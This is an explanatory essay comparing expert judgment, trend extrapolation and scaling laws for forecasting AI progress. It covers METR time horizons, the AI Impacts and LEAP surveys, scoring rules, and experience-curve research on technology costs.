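# Combining expert judgment, experience curves and scaling laws to forecast AI progress

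## Three ways to forecast AI progress and what each one forecasts

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, what they will cost, and when they will reach a given level of ability. Governments, companies and safety researchers plan around these estimates. Forecasters use three main methods. They ask experts or crowds for their judgment. They extend a trend in cost or performance, as engineers have long done for aircraft, solar panels and computer chips. Or they use scaling laws, formulas that predict how well an AI model will perform from the amount of computation that goes into it.

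The models in question are mostly large language models. A developer first trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, then usually trains it further on tasks such as programming. Customers then run the model, and both training it and running it take calculation. Researchers call this calculation *compute* and count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers track the *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

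Testers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, to measure what a finished model can do. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when models' scores are too close together to show which model is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 44% of it right in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023, near the level of human experts, and later models scored within a few points of one another.

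### One question put to all three methods

How long a software task, measured in human working time, will the best AI complete at the end of 2026? METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model relating human time to the model's chance of success. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

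A trend line needs only past readings and their dates. At the start of 2026, the record time horizon was about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the *doubling time* at around seven months over 2019 to 2025. The end of 2026 is thirteen months after the model's release, so the forecast for that date is 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours. The forecast depends on which years are used to estimate the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the same data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Extending the faster rate gives about 60 hours.

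Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used her judgment to answer the question in January 2026 and revisited her answer a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She started from the long-run trend, which she thought implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and moved up to 24 because recent doublings might have been faster. Her plausible range was about 15 to 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100. Some of her reasons came from outside the time horizon data, such as agents having written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. She had no formula for how much weight to give that evidence. In a panel of experts, each member does the same kind of exercise, turning their own mix of evidence into probabilities,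 and the organizer combines them.

A scaling law starts from compute. In the strict sense its output is a pretraining loss and not a number of hours, so the forecaster needs a further formula to get from one to the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go from compute to hours directly:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

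If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Had compute growth halved in late November 2025, a horizon starting at five hours would reach about 9.5 hours by the end of 2026. This is only an illustration, because Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI spending projections in which compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028. Their method therefore nearly matches the long-run trend line for 2026, but it forecasts month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, whereas the trend line gives 2029. They also checked the formula against two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in compute. Horizons rose with compute much as the formula requires, though they leveled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers do not treat the result as decisive.

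It may be impossible to say whether 24 hours or 100 was closer, and measurements on METR's old task set, at least, can't settle it. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable, and at the start of the year it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

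### How to read a forecast, and how to grade one

Most charts of AI progress use a *logarithmic scale*, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the gap from one hour to two is as wide as that from ten to twenty. Anything with a constant doubling time plots as a straight line, which is easy to extend. But equal distances don't necessarily mean equal difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

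The slope of such a line can also be much more certain than its height. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human completion times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to about eight months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. An eight-month error matters a good deal for a forecast about this December but hardly at all for one about the 2030s.

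A careful forecast gives a range as well as a central number. The *median* is the value the forecaster thinks equally likely to prove too high or too low. Cotra's 15 and 40 hours were her 20th and 80th percentiles, so she gave a one-in-five chance to a value below that *interval* and the same to a value above it. Trend lines come with intervals too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score, extends the trend in that score to October 2028, and converts the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper notes that such an extrapolation leaves out whatever drives the trend, so something could slow progress, or AI's own contribution to research could speed it up. The interval is therefore best read as conditional on the trend continuing, whereas Cotra's range could also reflect her doubts about the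 trend.

Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the things they call 20% likely happen about one time in five. Checking this takes a long list of forecasts with known outcomes. A *scoring rule* gives each forecast a score once its outcome is known. The most common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose the question is whether the best time horizon will exceed 40 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast implies a probability of about 0.2, so she scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no. Someone who said 0.6 would score 0.16 if yes and 0.36 if no, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

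Because the error is squared, a forecaster who exaggerates or hedges worsens her expected score. If she believes the true probability is q but states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest, and so best, at p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

### The chain from money to milestones

The time horizon is in the middle of a causal chain. Money buys chips, chips supply compute, more compute lowers the pretraining loss, and a lower loss tends to raise benchmark scores and time horizons. At some point, ability is high enough to pass a milestone that people care about, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND's reviewers define as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Each forecasting method is best suited to a different part of this chain.

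| Quantity | A typical question | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Money and chips | What will a unit of computing cost in 2030? | Experience curves and time trends |
| Compute | How much will the largest training run use? | Time trends, with judgments about budgets |
| Pretraining loss | How well will a model of that size predict text? | Scaling laws |
| Benchmark scores and time horizons | How long a task will the best model complete? | Time trends, or scaling laws with an added step |
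| Milestones | When will AI do the work of human researchers? | Judgment, or models that depend on judged inputs |

Inferring ability from loss is a long-standing weakness of scaling-law forecasts. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, grants that straight-line trends often continue for another year or two. But it objects that nobody knows which height of the line corresponds to which real ability. One can project perplexity, which is the pretraining loss in another unit, and still have no idea how well the resulting model will play chess.

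*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) closes part of that gap by extending a scaling law from compute to benchmark scores. It fits a formula to the results of a model family's smaller members, which take the test with hints of varying strength, and uses it to predict how the largest members will score without hints. It does not establish which scores would correspond to AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) modeled the arrival of an automated coder using three ways of deciding which measurements would correspond to one, and each forecaster chose personal weights for the three. Although the forecast involved a good deal of calculation, it still depended on judgment to connect measurements to the capability being forecast.

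Much apparent disagreement about AI comes from people forecasting different stages of its progress. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The target can easily change even within one document. The RAND review describes "high-level machine intelligence", a standard term in expert surveys, in two very different ways, once as machines that outperform humans at every task and elsewhere as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

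A dispute from November 2026 is partly of this kind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on the work AI does inside those companies. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who reads a date for automated research straight off the chart. It does less to discredit the chart itself, because METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

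Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in finding better algorithms, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more hardware. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that AI is already responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, and they forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027.

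### Where the methods came from, and why few of their forecasts have a grade

Research on judgmental forecasts draws mostly on expert surveys and forecasting tournaments. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found generalists who beat other participants year after year, and named them *superforecasters*. Trend forecasting is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of aircraft fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of the number built. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. The chip industry later planned its research around Moore's law, and Moore came to regard it as more or less self-fulfilling, so the trend lasted partly because the industry treated it as a target. Neural scaling laws are much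 newer. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early study in January 2020.

Sarma and colleagues divide the field a little differently, into expert surveys, crowd platforms and prediction markets, compute-centric models, and the extrapolation of empirical trends. The first two both rely on judgment. Scaling laws appear twice, as one of the empirical trends and as an ingredient of the compute-centric models. The review barely covers research on technology costs in the tradition of Wright and Moore, mentioning only that it would become more relevant if AI progress stalled. This seems strange, since the chain begins with the cost of chips.

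Their more important finding is that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI. AGI has not arrived by their definition, so nobody can compute a Brier score for a forecast of its date. Forecasters with a good record on precise, short-term questions may not do as well on a vague, long-term one. They also write that there is no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. They rate trends in compute as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one and specific AGI dates as a weak one, but these ratings cover how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict. Many forecasts of the earlier links resolve within a year or two, and most of the evidence about the three methods has to come from forecasts of those links.

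The review needs checking against its sources. Language models drafted most of it, and although its human authors report verifying every reference, it repeats a claim that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala first published in 2012 and had given up a decade before the review. They had claimed that, in a set of 95 predictions about AI, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title as Grace's.

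Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them, and this time the groups differed. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The corrected data are very sparse, and they show only that the groups expected different things, not whether the AGI researchers' predictions were more accurate.

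## Expert and crowd judgment

A group's forecast depends heavily on who is in it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, which published the survey. Anthropic's staff may know more because they see new models before the public does, but people who expect little of AI are also unlikely to take a job there.

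### From a question to a group forecast

Turning many people's opinions into one forecast takes several steps, and the organizer makes debatable choices at each one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a good example, the 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace.

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI research venues. It found about 20,000 email addresses, offered $50 to take part, and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people it contacted. A low response rate can bias the results if people with certain views are more likely to answer, so the invitation described the topic only vaguely, as the future of AI progress. Even so, according to the survey's methods *FAQ*, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only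 84% as likely as average to respond. They also expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The organizer also needs a *resolution rule*, which defines in advance what will count as the event happening. A forecast of a benchmark score is easy to resolve because anyone can look up the result. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. That definition works for a study of opinion, but forecasts based on it would be hard to score because nobody can observe what a lab could have done.

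Each respondent gave three points on a probability distribution instead of a single date. Half were given fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were given fixed years and asked how likely the outcome was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two versions should produce the same curve, but for human-level AI, the fixed-probability group put a 50% chance on it within 17 years and the fixed-year group within 34. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, and the researchers weighted them equally.

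They then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that one respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The group result barely changed, though, when Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly.

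The method of merging the curves matters much more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski preferred the median, though with very low confidence that it was better. In the raw answers, the mean probability that machines could do every human occupation within 20 years was 12% and the median was 2%, because most respondents put it near zero and a minority put it high. Averaging dates instead of probabilities doesn't work, because some respondents answered "never", which the researchers coded as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of that milestone came to about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

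A mean of probabilities is also insensitive to very low forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, while forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, even though one forecaster is now ten times as skeptical. An alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*. The organizer converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n forecasters' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. This gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. The method makes sense only if people who say 0.1% really mean it, and it fails when anyone says 0% or 100%. Adamczewski couldn't use it because too many of the survey's fitted curves came very close to 0% or 100%.

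Tournament organizers often *extremize* the merged forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%. One simple way is to raise its odds to a power greater than one. With a power of two, an average of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 84% (odds of 49 to 9). The reasoning is that forecasters who each reach 70% from separate evidence would be more confident if they could see all of it. If they share the same evidence or the same blind spot, extremizing only makes the group overconfident. This is a real danger when forecasting AI dates. For example, a group that wrongly gave an early arrival only a 20% chance would drop to 6%.

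Opinion surveys mostly omit the last step, scoring the forecasts. AI Impacts paid its respondents for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and many of the dates they forecast are decades away.

### Surveys, tournaments, panels and markets

A survey collects answers from many people once. It can be large and fairly representative, but its results quickly become outdated, and a repeat usually reaches different people. In a tournament, participants answer a fixed list of questions, most of which resolve soon, so the organizer can score the answers and identify good forecasters. In a standing panel, the same people repeatedly answer new questions, so the organizer can see who changed their mind and who was right.

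Prediction markets combine forecasts through prices. Traders buy contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Anyone who disagrees can profit by trading, and the price can move within minutes of news. This works less well for distant events, because traders have to lock up money for years to earn a modest return. Crowd platforms such as Metaculus also update constantly but use points instead of money. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts there of when AI systems will pass certain capability thresholds have moved from 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for questions that include robotics.

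The shift toward earlier dates in surveys, markets and compute-based models seems to strengthen the case that AGI is closer, but only partly. The forecasters were all watching the same AI models come out, so their revisions are far from independent. If a group keeps revising its probability for an event by a given year in the same direction, it was probably too slow to take in evidence that was already available.

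### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes as 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The most widely quoted result is the forecast for *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2023 was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

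The same survey also included a question about *full automation of labor*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the forecast for full automation was 69 years later, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't just reflect different kinds of respondents.

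They don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Others may have estimated when automation would be adopted, although they were instructed to consider only when it would be feasible. Sarma and colleagues make this last mistake when they write that the full automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

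Adamczewski found that the 2047 date had spread much more widely than the 2116 one. He combined the two questions and took the median across respondents, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the questions seems better than quoting only the earlier date, but the two answers can't both be right, and there is no evidence that the truth lies between them.

The comparison between years is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) originally gave 2059, before corrections to the analysis.) In the 2023 survey, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey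 covered six venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the others.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so it was reasonable for researchers to update. But the expected dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. It is strange for researchers to learn so much more about the 2040s than about the next decade. Perhaps many had not thought carefully about human-level AI until ChatGPT made the subject hard to avoid, in which case the 13-year shift is partly a delayed reaction to progress before 2022.

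Mathematics provided an early test of these forecasts. In the 2023 survey, researchers predicted that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in about 27 years, around 2050. Their example was any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median forecast for the same milestone was about 2054, if anything later than before. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

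A median that is 28 years out does not by itself prove poor calibration, since someone with a median of 2054 can still give the next two years a small chance. But very few people seem to have put much probability on those years. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on a forecasting panel, put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress of this kind in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

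### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Todd's panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run through 2028. The institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, sends monthly questions to more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists give probabilities or quantiles with written explanations, which totaled 1.7 million words over the first three rounds, or waves.

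The kind of expert made little difference in those waves. The institute compared the expert groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (8%) were statistically significant, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Individuals disagreed much more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

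The institute misreported the answers to one question in the first wave. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

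An expected share of votes differs from the probability of an outcome. A post on a statistics blog, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), gives the example of a candidate with a forecast vote share of 52%, plus or minus 2 points. If the error follows a normal distribution, that candidate has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote.

Suppose a LEAP panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so the average share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. This is her best answer because the institute penalizes squared errors. If it penalized absolute errors, her best answer would be 10%, the more likely of the two shares. Neither answer equals the 20% chance she gives rapid progress. Someone who was sure that progress would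 be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 23%.

Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and within weeks the institute changed its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. But the average still mixes two quantities in unknown proportions, because at least one superforecaster on the panel gave a probability instead of a share, and others probably did the same. People also disagreed about the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. Some readers found this absurdly fast for the slowest option, while some panelists thought AI could already do it.

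The institute had good reason to use a vote, because people in 2030 may well disagree about whether AI progress has been rapid, and a vote at least gives the organizers a result to score forecasts against. The panel's eighth wave (April 20 to May 11, 2026) used a vote again for a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened.

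The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

This question does not repeat the earlier mistake. A majority either agrees or doesn't, so 80% really is a probability, and a Brier score can grade it. But it is the probability of a vote, which is not quite the probability of AGI:

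P(majority agrees) = P(AGI) × P(majority agrees, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(majority agrees, given no AGI)

Someone who thinks AGI has an 88% chance of arriving by 2100, that a majority would recognize it 90% of the time, and that a majority would wrongly declare it 5% of the time if it had not arrived should put the chance of a majority agreeing at 80%. The 2050 date is also a forecast of when a majority will agree, according to the median expert, and people may argue for years about whether a system qualifies. A vote in the 2040s would need a successor to LEAP, whose members might read the definition differently. The institute's own post has a second definition in a footnote, which requires AI to beat top human performance and not just the 90th percentile.

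A larger problem is that the 2050 date assumes the vote happens by 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance doesn't pass one half until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median panelist on one question may not be the median panelist on the other. The 2027 forecast from Lifland and colleagues came six months later and is for a different milestone, AI that could replace the best human researchers. But it would be odd for AGI to take another two decades after that, so most of the gap must be real disagreement.

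LEAP's experts and superforecasters have become more bullish since 2025, judging by their answers to another question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. They rated that impact on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, a change in membership can't explain the rise. The rise was modest, though, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

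### What judgment adds, and where it goes wrong

People can make forecasts where no data series exists, and they can depart from a past trend when they expect the world to change. In one LEAP question, extending the past trend gave 6.8% growth in US white-collar jobs by 2030, whereas the median expert forecast 2%. Panelists can also weigh political and economic events that have no counterpart in past data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in LEAP's fourth wave, some panelists explained high valuations and the rush to build data centers as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without many new hires. Extrapolating past investment would give the same forecast in either case.

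Judgment has had some success with economic questions. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. A forecast that assumed the economy would move in step with benchmark scores would have been wrong.

People also have to decide what a forecast is about. No curve determines whether AGI should include robotics, or how expensive a system can be and still count as AGI. AI Impacts also makes a more general argument for surveys. Every AI policy already relies on guesses about the future, and where there are no good quantitative models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people often beat the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. This seems like a good reason to run surveys, but it gives no reason to trust the exact dates they produce.

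Sensitivity to wording is the best-documented fault, and the 69-year gap is not the most extreme example. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI. When the questionnaire included the odds of some rare events as examples, their estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but their forecasts still differed by 17 years depending on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities.

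Forecasters also update slowly, and Todd's account of his own errors helps explain why. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He hedged by setting many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was defensible, but the faster trend continued and the forecasts were too low. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further.

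Todd's other mistake was to expect linear growth in something that grows exponentially. If a benchmark score has just risen from 2% to 4%, three more gains of two points would bring it to 10%, while three more doublings would bring it to 32%. The doubling has to slow as the score approaches 100%, but a linear forecast will be far too low well before then. Experts may have made a similar mistake on the fourth wave's coding benchmark, where a new model reached their median forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. Todd had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

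## Experience curves and time trends in technology

Researchers can test a forecasting formula on the past by fitting it to costs up to 1990, for example, and comparing its forecast for 2000 with the real figure. They call this a *hindcast*, and they can repeat it for many other dates and products. They can't fairly test today's experts this way, because the experts remember what happened. Researchers also know the history when they choose which formulas to test, but a formula with only one or two adjustable numbers gives them little room to exploit it. The largest hindcasts cover products such as chemicals, solar panels and memory chips, and they are the best evidence on how far to trust a trend.

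### Two formulas that usually agree

An experience curve relates a product's cost to the number of units that manufacturers have ever made. Under Wright's law,

cost = a·X^(−b)

where X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the *learning rate*, the share by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b = 0.32. A part that costs $100 after 1,000 units will then cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. Engineers also apply the rule to technologies still in development. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it for the magnets and lasers of fusion plants, with the minus sign placed inside b, so that the learning rate becomes 1 − 2^b.

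A time trend leaves production out:

cost = c·e^(−μt)

Here t is the number of years since the start, c is the initial cost, and μ is the rate of decline. This formula is the generalized form of Moore's law. If factories stop making a product, its cost stops falling under Wright's law but keeps falling every year under the time trend.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the formulas become the same if production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production is X = X₀·e^(gt), where X₀ is its starting level and g its growth rate. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

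cost = a·X₀^(−b)·e^(−bgt)

which is a time trend with c = a·X₀^(−b) and μ = b·g. No amount of cost data from such a product can show which formula is right.

For example, if the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production grows 30% a year, then b = 0.322, g = ln 1.3 = 0.262, and μ = 0.322 × 0.262 = 0.084, so cost falls by about 8% a year under either formula. The two forecasts differ only if growth changes. If growth in cumulative production slowed to 10% a year, cost would fall by 3% a year under Wright's law but still by 8% under the time trend. Ten years later, a product that had cost $100 when growth slowed would cost $74 under Wright's law and $43 under the time trend.

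### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the first large comparison in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, each covering 10 to 39 years. They tested Wright's law, the time trend and four alternatives. One alternative was Wright's law with a one-year delay. Another, Goddard's law, makes cost depend on annual rather than cumulative production. A third combined Wright's law with Goddard's law, and the fourth combined Wright's law with the time trend.

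For each possible starting year, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast the cost in each later year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. The time trend's errors grew a little faster with the length of the forecast, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, which suggests that past experience contains some information that current scale does not.

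The formula that combined Wright's law with the time trend fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of a fall in cost is due to each, and a small error in that split can ruin a forecast. Combining two good methods in one model therefore does not necessarily improve its forecasts.

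The lead for Wright's law is less impressive than it looks, because the law forecasts cost from cumulative production, while the time trend uses only the date. In a hindcast, the researcher can look up how much manufacturers went on to produce. A real forecaster has to predict that too, and any mistake adds to the error in the cost forecast.

Errors grew steadily with the forecasting horizon. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that its square root rose by roughly 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges imply an expected error of about a factor of two after 11 years and a factor of five after 21.

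Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

### From a line to a range of outcomes

Nagy and colleagues forecast solar prices by extending a line fitted to all the past data. Expensive materials had recently pushed prices above that line, so their forecast for the next year was far below the latest price.

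Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest price instead. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + shock

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, which measures how much the yearly change in cost varies. A shock doesn't wear off. If expensive materials raise the cost by 10% this year, the whole expected path rises by 10%, and costs then fall at the usual rate from that higher level. On average, this model produced better forecasts than a fitted line, especially over short horizons.

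The model also makes it possible to calculate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes and subtracts μτ from the latest log cost. New shocks will arrive every year, and because they are independent their variances add up to σ²τ. The estimate of μ will also be wrong, with a variance of σ²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². Altogether,

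variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, the τ²/m term is the larger one, and not knowing the true slope adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. This matters for AI, where many data series are only a few years long.

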